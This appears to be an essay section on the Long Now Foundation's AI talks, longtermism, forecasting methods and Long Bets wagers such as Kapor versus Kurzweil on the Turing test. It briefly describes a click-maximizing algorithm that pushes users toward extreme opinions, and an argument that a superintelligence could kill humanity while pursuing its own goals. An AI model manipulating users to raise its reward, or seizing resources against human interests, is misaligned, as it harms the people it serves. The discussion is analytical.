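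One small piece of evidence suggests that a library could do this job. *Attention is All You Need* (deepfates, 2026), an essay for the foundation's journal, describes moving to an abandoned commune with thousands of books and decades of meeting notes in its attic. The reading helped the new residents learn quickly. They repaired a water turbine and the solar panels, and worked out why their cabins kept filling with smoke. However, the old notes also regularly mention a "Town run", and a collapse would take away the shops that stock spare parts.

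Books work without power, but they convey skills badly. Kelly's complaint about thinkism applies here, since nobody learns to smelt iron by reading alone. The only set is also poorly located, on the San Francisco waterfront, in earthquake country, where few survivors of a general collapse would know to look for it. If civilization did fall and rise repeatedly, as in Vinge's Wheel of Time, a few hundred practical books copied cheaply and left in many towns would probably be more useful. The Manual is good at getting people at a bar to think about what they depend on.

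### Possible Minds, 2019

Six weeks after Rees's second talk, the literary agent John Brockman brought three contributors to his essay collection *Possible Minds* to the same hall. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Possible Minds* (2019), Brockman interviewed the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Kelly then ran the discussion.

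Russell warned that the purpose we put into a machine has to be the one we desire, because "otherwise we're toast," as quoted in The Long Now Foundation's *The purpose that we put into the machine*. His example, which the investor Steve Jurvetson recorded in *The Long Now Panel on Possible Minds* (2019), was social media. The company wants clicks, so it gives a learning algorithm the goal of maximizing them. The designers expect the algorithm to find what each person likes, but it can also get more clicks by making a person's opinions more extreme, because people with extreme opinions are more predictable and reliably click on extreme material. This can happen without ill will in the algorithm and without anyone having asked for it.

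Russell added that 50 lines of code had destroyed the EU, NATO and democracy. All three still exist, and Jurvetson argued with him about the feedback loop that evening. Whether changing users' tastes increases the algorithm's reward depends on how far ahead it optimizes. If only the next click is rewarded, changing tastes does not help, although the algorithm may still change them by accident. Changing them can help if the reward includes clicks over the following months. The example shows how a badly chosen goal can do harm, but not how much of the politics of the 2010s such a goal explains.

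Brooks said that when a person does one task well, we can usually guess what else they can do, but that people wrongly judge machines the same way. Gopnik said that three- and four-year-olds were better at working out causes than the best scientists, and that deep learning, which finds statistical patterns in huge data sets, was showing its limits at creating new ideas. Brooks's point has held up better. AI systems have since produced new mathematics, including OpenAI's 2026 result on the exponent of matrix multiplication, while remaining poor at some tasks that look easier. The Long Now Foundation reports that Gopnik also expected AI to change humanity profoundly without our noticing, though the public arguments of the past few years suggest that people have noticed.

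Russell seems to be the only speaker in the main series who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. His slot at the foundation was a third of an evening. He was already lecturing on alignment when Krakovna (2015) recommended one of his talks, on containing AI and aligning its values with ours.

### Symbiosis and dominance, 2025 and 2026

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who runs a basic research group at Google, has done more than any other speaker to shape the foundation's recent treatment of AI. He spoke at Fort Mason on September 16, 2025. The Long Now Foundation's *What is Intelligence?* (2025) calls his view functionalist, meaning that he defines intelligence by what a system does, so cells, brains and computers can all have it.

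In a transcript of the talk, *What is Intelligence?* (2025), he began by admitting that he had been wrong to assume that general intelligence would need some trick from neuroscience and to think it naive to expect it from bigger models. Then his colleagues enlarged a program that predicted the next word, much like the one in a phone keyboard, and it began to hold conversations. He now thinks artificial general intelligence has arrived. He said the people who coined the term around 2000 would have recognized it in today's models, but progress was so continuous that nobody could point to the moment it happened.

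His main evidence about cooperation came from an experiment with 8,192 "tapes", each a row of 64 random bytes. Only 8 of a byte's 256 possible values are instructions, so an average tape starts with just two instructions. The computer picks two tapes at random, joins them, runs them as one program, separates them and puts them back. For several million rounds little happens. Then programs that copy themselves suddenly take over. In one run the most common tape had about 5,000 copies, and an average pairing carried out 4,784 operations, up from two at the start.

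This happened even without random mutation. Agüera y Arcas explains it by symbiogenesis, the merging of separate living things into a new one. Tiny fragments that copy a byte or two combine into larger copiers, and those combine again. The biologist Lynn Margulis showed that mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, were once free-living bacteria, and Agüera y Arcas thinks such mergers happen constantly. He considers human intelligence collective too, since nobody can transplant an organ or reach the moon alone. He sees AI, which learned from human writing, as the next merger.

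He concluded that people who expect AI to take over wrongly assume that different kinds of beings fight over rank the way monkeys do. Bacteria did not disappear when complex cells evolved, and animals' guts gave them new places to live.

There are three problems with this. First, in his own experiment a single program ended up with about 60 percent of the tapes, and programs that could not copy themselves were overwritten. Second, mitochondria survived their merger but can no longer live on their own, and most people would not want a partnership that left them so dependent. Third, the best-known case for fearing AI does not depend on dominance. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which came out on the day of the talk, argues that a superintelligence could kill everyone as a side effect of using the world's energy and materials for its own goals, much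 as builders destroy anthills.

The moderator, Benjamin Bratton, joked about arranging a cage match with Yudkowsky. Agüera y Arcas conceded that history includes aggressive symbioses, die-offs and collapses, and said he did not want to sound "too Pollyanna". This concession matters more than he suggested, because people worried about extinction are worried about humans, who can vanish even as life as a whole grows more complex.

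The other AI talks of 2025 also focused on topics other than losing control of AI. Bratton, a philosopher of technology, called it "the happiest news possible" that the evolution of intelligence does not peak with humans. The artist K Allado-McDowell talked about making art with neural networks. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Inspired by Intelligence* (2025), Kim Carson, who had worked on AI in education at IBM, sees AI as a mirror rather than a threat or a savior. Kate Crawford, the most critical speaker, placed AI in a long line of technologies that extract more than they regenerate, such as the undersea cables whose insulation devastated rubber forests. Kelly asked her what an AI that avoided this would look like.

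The first new episodes of 2026 were mostly about subjects other than AI. The one closest to AI, according to the Long Now Foundation, featured the mathematician Nina Miolane. Her laboratory plotted the firing of a group of neurons and found that it formed a torus, or doughnut shape. An artificial network trained on the same task produced the same shape.

On October 22, 2026, the foundation brought Agüera y Arcas back for a conversation with the writer and broadcaster Baratunde Thurston. The Long Now Foundation's *On Interdependence* (2026) gave the theme as how cooperation, rather than dominance, will shape human survival over the next 10,000 years. Thurston draws on Indigenous thought, in which interdependence is a law that all living systems follow and also something people can choose to honor. A longer announcement by the foundation said that both speakers regard dominance as the exception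 in nature and symbiosis as the rule. But in biology, symbiosis means living closely together and includes parasitism, so it can be common without benefiting everyone involved. The program also paired two speakers who agree, whereas Sterling, Kurzweil and Vinge had at least disagreed with one another, though on separate nights.

The foundation published the essay by deepfates the same day, ahead of the third issue of its print journal, *Pace Layers*. The essay opens with a mock funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3 Sonnet, a retired Anthropic language model, where people gave eulogies for what they described as a mind they had met. deepfates argues that societies are made of shared attention, communicated intentions and coordinated actions, and that because AI can do all of these with people, its arrival "accelerates all the pace layers at once."

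If that is right, it is a problem for Brand's model, in which slow layers absorb the shocks that fast ones create. The claim is plausible for commerce and infrastructure, and perhaps for culture, but much less so for nature, the slowest layer, because forests and lungs change at their own pace. The upper layers are more likely to pull further away from nature, which is the kind of strain Brand warned about.

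### The foundation and longtermism

Rees's argument about the sun closely resembles the case for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill makes that case in three steps in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*.

1. Future people count. If you leave broken glass on a path and a child steps on it, the injury is just as bad whether it happens next week or in a hundred years.
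2. There may be very many of them. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and ours has used up roughly 300,000. With eight billion people alive at a time and lives of 70 years, the remaining 700,000 years would hold 8 billion × 700,000 ÷ 70 = 80 trillion people.
3. We can affect how their lives go, or whether they live at all, by preventing extinction and by keeping bad values or governments from becoming permanent.

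These numbers dominate any comparison. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 80 million lives on average. The same calculation over the foundation's 10,000 years gives about 1.1 trillion future people and 1.1 million lives saved, roughly 70 times fewer. MacAskill's colleague Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of its prospects, within a century. He put the risk from AI alone at one in ten. Someone who accepts those figures would probably give AI more than 7 percent of a lecture series.

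The foundation instead asks people to take responsibility for "the people, species, and systems we'll never meet or create". Longtermists would usually value some of these only for what they do for people or other sentient beings. The foundation also values continuity, which means maintaining institutions, languages and old trees. Introducing a 2023 conversation between two novelists, it said that we must be able to imagine a future we want to live in before we can reach it. These ideas do not rank one cause above another. Brand says that once people hold longer timeframes in mind, they start to ask what to do on Monday, but the foundation mostly leaves the answer to them.

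The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, attacked the view in *Against Longtermism*, a 2021 essay for the magazine Aeon. Torres distinguishes longtermism from simply caring about future generations and objects to how it adds up lives. Torres argues that when trillions of possible future people are counted, a disaster that kills millions but leaves humanity able to recover looks minor, and that leaders could use the same reasoning to justify terrible acts. MacAskill replies that concern for the future does not license violating people's rights, and that much of what he recommends, such as preventing pandemics and developing clean energy, also helps people alive today. The first point is sensible, but it concedes that adding up lives this way is dangerous without a separate limit. The second is true of his main examples, but it also means that people could support those policies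 without being longtermists.

Another objection concerns the third step. Nobody can predict the consequences of most acts over thousands of years, so we may have no idea which ones help. MacAskill answers that we should look for effects that persist, and extinction is the clearest case because it cannot be reversed. Longtermists can therefore reply to the founders' old worry that nobody is responsible for an unforeseeable future. They can say that there should still be people in the year 12000, even if we don't know what those people will want.

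The documented links between Long Now and longtermism are thin. The strongest is through Rees, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge (CSER, *Chatham House lecture*, 2019). The centre promoted his second seminar (CSER, *Lord Martin Rees Long Now Foundation*, 2019) and had hosted Russell's 2015 lecture on the future of AI. Julia Galef, a writer popular in effective altruism, the movement from which longtermism grew, also spoke in the series. MacAskill, Ord and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to establish existential risk as a subject, do not appear in the list of seminars.

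The foundation and the longtermist movement also have different funders. On its *Talks* page, the Long Now Foundation thanks its board, several individual donors and the John Templeton Foundation, which also paid for the October 2026 conversation. The page does not mention Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of longtermist work. A shared speaker shows that the two groups had contact, but not that either influenced the other, and the similar language could easily have arisen separately. MacAskill and Ord settled on the word "longtermism" in 2017, when the foundation was 21 years old, but they drew their argument chiefly from academic philosophy, especially Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, published in 1984.

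## Forecasting and Long Bets: predictions since 2002 and how they have fared

Nobody can judge Rees's 50-50 estimate or Ord's one in six until the century is over, and in the worst case there would be no survivors to judge them. Peter Schwartz and Paul Saffo, who are close to the foundation, teach ways of preparing for the future that mostly avoid such numbers. Long Bets, the foundation's register of wagers, requires claims to have a date.

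### Schwartz's scenarios and Saffo's rules

Schwartz practised scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell and described it in his 1991 book *The Art of the Long View*.

1. Name the decision you have to make.
2. List the forces that could make it turn out well or badly, from rivals and customers to politics and population.
3. Rank the forces by how much they matter and how uncertain they are.
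4. Take the two that come out highest on both counts and cross them, which gives four possible worlds.
5. Write a story of how each world came about.
6. Test the decision in all four, and change it if it works in only one.
7. Choose early signs that would show which world is arriving.

An airline deciding how many pilots to train over the next 20 years doesn't know whether regulators will allow passenger flights without pilots, or whether people will fly more. These two uncertainties give four scenarios. Comparing them helps the airline decide, because it can see that a training plan that works only if regulators refuse and traffic booms is a gamble, even without knowing what regulators will do. But the planners don't predict which scenario will happen, so almost no outcome can prove them wrong, and the exercise can't show who forecasts well.

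Saffo, a Silicon Valley forecaster on the foundation's board, published six rules for forecasting in the Harvard Business Review in 2007. His aim, as quoted by the Long Now Foundation, is to tell people what they need to know "to take meaningful action in the present." He begins by drawing a cone of uncertainty. Nova (2007) explains in *Paul Saffo's tools and hints about forecast* that the cone marks out the possibilities that spread from a particular moment or event. Inside it the forecaster looks for S-curves, since change tends to start slowly, shoot up and then level off. Early signs of the steep part often look like oddities, so Saffo advises collecting things that don't fit. In a desert race for driverless cars, for example, the best entrant covered about seven miles in March 2004, and five vehicles finished the course in October 2005.

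His other rules are to hold strong opinions weakly, to look back twice as far as you look forward, and to know when not to forecast at all. At his 2008 seminar, according to the Long Now Foundation (2008), he added that new technologies take 20 years to become an overnight success, so an easy way to find the next one is to look for a field that has been failing for 20 years. Neural networks would have been an excellent choice that year, since they had mostly disappointed people after the excitement of the late 1980s and took off in 2012. But many other fields also fit the rule in 2008, and most of them are still failing.

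### How Long Bets works

Kelly and Brand opened the register in 2002. Anyone may post a prediction, with an argument for it, as long as the subject matters to society or science and the date is at least two years away. A prediction becomes a bet when somebody challenges it, publishes a counterargument and puts up money. Both sides pay at the start, so neither can default, and the stakes go to the winner's chosen charity. WIRED's *Wanna Bet* (2002) reported that the founders hoped to learn from the whole collection which kinds of truths are easiest to forecast and which kinds of people are right most reliably.

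The Long Bets register is too small to yield useful statistics on forecasting. Clear Creek Partners' blog post "A tax on bullsh*t" counted 751 predictions, only some of which had found a challenger. The Long Now Foundation (2013) reviewed three recent rulings, on the Russian software industry, American driving and the US presidential election process. In "Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity", the essayist Gwern complains that the website was close to unusable for several years and that the project never caught on, and recommends winding it down. That seems too harsh, because a few of the bets are worth having even if nobody can draw statistics from them.

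The most famous Long Bet is the investor Warren Buffett's. He bet that a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would beat a selection of funds of hedge funds over the ten years from the start of 2008. Ted Seides of Protégé Partners picked the hedge funds, and conceded in May 2017, seven months before the bet was due to end. Over the nine years to the end of 2016, the index fund had returned 7.1 percent a year, which turns $100 into about $185. The hedge funds had returned 2.1 percent a year, which turns $100 into about $121.

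### Kapor against Kurzweil

The first entry in the register is Mitchell Kapor's prediction that "By 2029 no computer – or 'machine intelligence' – will have passed the Turing Test." In the test, judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is the machine. Ray Kurzweil challenged the prediction. Under *Bet 1*, $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

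Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that people have bodies and feelings, learn mainly by experience, and never write down most of what they learn this way. He concluded that a computer that learned by reading would lack the knowledge a determined judge would ask about. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning the quiz show Jeopardy (as IBM's Watson did in 2011), since both reward stored facts. But he thought a machine that had read a whole library would be as easy to spot as a human savant. He also noted that AI researchers had long promised too much, and that treating the brain as a computer was a metaphor, like the older comparison to a telephone switchboard.

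Kurzweil argued from his law of accelerating returns. To estimate the hardware a mind needs, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations a second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

He expected ordinary chips to reach that level before 2020. For the software, he relied on reverse-engineering the brain, and he expected scanners the size of blood cells to travel through its capillaries within 20 to 25 years. He thought the brain's design must be manageable because he estimated that the human genome, without its repetition, contains only 23 million bytes of useful information. He attributed the rest of the brain's complexity to its encounters with the world, so an AI would need an education. Once it had mastered basic language, it could read everything people had written.

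The capillary scanners were never built, and developers made progress without them. Kurzweil was right that machines would learn by reading, but he expected them to master language first, whereas language models learned to use language by reading. This is a problem for Kapor's argument too. People may never write down most of what it is like to have a body, but they write about their bodies constantly, and a model that has read enough of this can discuss a stubbed toe quite convincingly. The bet will decide whether it could keep doing so for two hours with a judge who is trying to expose it.

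### The rules of the bet

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) describes the full procedure. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they appoint, sit on a committee and together choose its third member. The committee selects three judges and three people to compete with the computer, and the judges may not know any of these people. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text message for two hours each, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates may lie about their lives, but the people may not use any help from machine intelligence, whether from an implant or an ordinary computer.

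The computer has to succeed in two ways. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people. Suppose the ranks come out like this:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
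| Person A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Person B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Person C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The computer's median rank of 3 beats those of B and C, so it passes the ranking, even though every judge found at least one person less human than the machine.

A session consists of at least three trials, and there is no rule on how many of them the computer must pass. This gap matters a great deal. Imagine a perfect impostor, so good that the judges rank the candidates at random and each simply calls the lowest-ranked one the machine. Its median is 3 or 4 half the time, and then it always passes. With a median of 1 it always fails. With a median of 2 it occasionally scrapes through, which adds another 1/16. So its chance of passing a single trial is

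1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16, or about 56 percent.

Kapor could win the bet even against a machine that nobody can tell from a person. Such a machine would succeed 92 percent of the time if it had to pass at least one of three trials, 59 percent if it had to pass at least two, and 18 percent if it had to pass all three.

Other provisions favor Kurzweil. He may call for a session before the final one in 2029 if he raises the money for it, and an early failure wouldn't lose him the bet. The foundation doesn't have to run more than two early sessions.

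### Recent Turing tests

One experiment has produced headlines that AI has passed the Turing test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then choose the human. In their March 2025 results, judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that PNAS published the study in May 2026 and that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test. The models did better when the researchers told them to act like ordinary people instead of polished assistants.

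A machine exactly like a person would score 50 percent. A score of 73 percent means the judges noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They had a mistaken idea of how people chat, which they might well correct over two hours or after a few practice rounds.

Sharon Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit in their January 2025 experiment, and only one participant mistook the machine for the person. They used GPT-4 Turbo, which was already old.

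None of this settles the bet, because only a session run by the bet's own committee counts, and there seems to have been none. Each judge in that session would have two hours with each candidate rather than five minutes. The machine would also have to outrank two of three people, which is harder than being picked as the human from a pair. The committee will probably look for tougher judges than the volunteers in most experiments. Kurzweil said on the *Ray Kurzweil* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that the judge should know a good deal about what computers can and can't do, and that even an average engineer might miss things.

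Kurzweil has applied this standard against his own interest. In 2014 the organizers of a contest in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil posted a transcript to show how poor the program was, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims, which followed. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), the philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport finds people still divided between those who think language models have passed and are intelligent, those who think they have passed without being intelligent, and those who think they haven't passed.

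In September 2026 Kurzweil still stood by his forecast of about 2029, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report from ma.hu. Kapor does not seem to have publicly revised his 2002 argument. In October 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave an 85 percent chance of "yes" to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor* bet. Models have since become much more capable, but the test doesn't reward all of their new abilities. The best machines will have to hide most of what they can do, because proving a hard theorem in ten seconds, for example, would reveal that a candidate is a machine.

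### Rees against Pinker

Martin Rees, who spoke twice in the seminars, predicted on Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than December 31, 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Hennessy notes in *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* that Rees's 2003 book instead described an event that "will have killed a million people". The Long Bets terms are easier to meet, since casualties there should ideally include people who need hospital treatment.

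Rees reasoned that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. He worried less about organized terrorists than about loners with the mentality of people who write computer viruses, and he expected regulation to work about as well as the drug laws. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400. He argued that people find disasters likely because they can picture them, and that pessimists get credit for being serious. He also pointed out that nothing like this had happened before, and that the largest bioterrorist attack he could cite, by the Rajneeshee cult, made 751 people ill and killed none. He added that few people want senseless destruction, that fewer still could engineer a germ, and that elaborate plots tend to go wrong.

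These arguments are good ones about terrorism, but they apply much less to accidents, which don't require anyone to intend harm. Pinker did mention an anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons plant that killed 66 people. But many virologists suspect that the 1977 influenza pandemic, which killed several hundred thousand, began in a laboratory or a vaccine trial, so the record was less reassuring than he suggested.

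COVID-19 passed a million deaths well within the time allowed, so the outcome depended only on where the virus came from. Their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), explains that the bet excluded natural pandemics and that Pinker wouldn't have accepted it otherwise. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men agreed at once that they couldn't rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and they put off the decision. Pinker deserves some credit for this, since he could have claimed the money for his charity.

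The following year they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Ridley, a science writer who thinks Rees was right about Wuhan, reviewed the list in December 2024. It included China's own agency, the World Health Organization, several agencies that had never taken a position, and Public Health England, which no longer existed. The bettors had adopted the test from a Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which closed with forecasters giving it a 1 percent chance and resolved as "No".

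Pinker won by the agreed test, although Long Bets does not appear to have published a ruling. He had told Ridley that he was uncertain about the origin but would put the chance of a lab leak at 0.6, which means he thought his opponent was probably right. In *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) called the original bet "too-vague-to-settle" and agreed that his victory did not resolve the scientific question.

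Later assessments haven't answered the question either. Weeks after the deadline, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence and without new evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency still considered both a laboratory and a natural origin plausible. The CIA's view wouldn't have counted in any case, because it isn't a public health agency. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, as 23 of its 27 original members recount in Nature's *COVID's origins*.

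### Pilotless planes and an offer to Elon Musk

In another early bet, Craig Mundie of Microsoft predicted that "By 2030, commercial passengers will routinely fly in pilotless planes", and Eric Schmidt, then running Google, disagreed. Airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit, and regulators move slowly, so Schmidt is well ahead. But in March 2025 China's aviation authority licensed two companies to carry paying passengers in EHang's small pilotless electric aircraft, at first mainly for sightseeing. If thousands of tourists take such flights in 2029, Mundie could argue that commercial passengers routinely fly without a pilot. Schmidt could reply that a two-seat craft with 16 propellers is not the kind of plane the bet was about.

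Kelly tried to bring in a much larger wager in 2022. Musk had said that he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence did not arrive by 2029, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet against him. Marcus named five tasks, and a system that managed three would win Musk the bet:

- follow a film and explain what is going on in it
- do the same with a novel
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
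- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) recount that other experts joined in until the pool reached $500,000, and that Kelly offered to host the bet next to Kapor and Kurzweil's. Musk never replied, so there is no bet. He might have won. AI systems now write long programs and translate difficult proofs into checkable form, as OpenAI did with the exponent of matrix multiplication, and the film and novel tasks look much easier than they did in 2022. The cooking task is probably the safest of Marcus's five choices. The words "any" and "bug-free" could still be disputed, since one proof that AI couldn't translate or one obscure bug could count as a failure.

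### Wording a prediction so that someone can judge it

Buffett's bet was easy to judge because he and Seides named a public index, two dates and a method of measurement. They also agreed to measure returns after all fees and costs. Otherwise, Seides could have argued about the hedge funds' results before fees, and Buffett expected the funds to lose mainly because their fees were high.

Rees and Pinker were just as clear about the number of casualties, but the claim also depended on the cause, and they had not decided who would rule on that or what would happen if nobody could. The test they found later counted silence from the agencies as "No". This made the bet decidable, but the result now depended on whether officials would commit themselves rather than on where the virus came from. Rees and Pinker could have asked a panel of scientists for a probability at the deadline and split the $400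 in that proportion. At Pinker's own figure of 0.6, Rees's charity would have received $240.

A word like "routinely" needs to be defined with a number. Mundie and Schmidt could have agreed on a million passengers a year in aircraft with at least 20 seats. That narrower claim would have been more useful because both men would know in 2030 who had won. Some people would find it petty, and it leaves out things a reader in 2002 might have cared about, such as air taxis.

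Kapor and Kurzweil went furthest in replacing a large, vague question with a procedure, and their committee still has time to improve it. Before anyone knows which choices would favor which side, the committee should decide how many trials the computer has to pass and how expert the judges should be.
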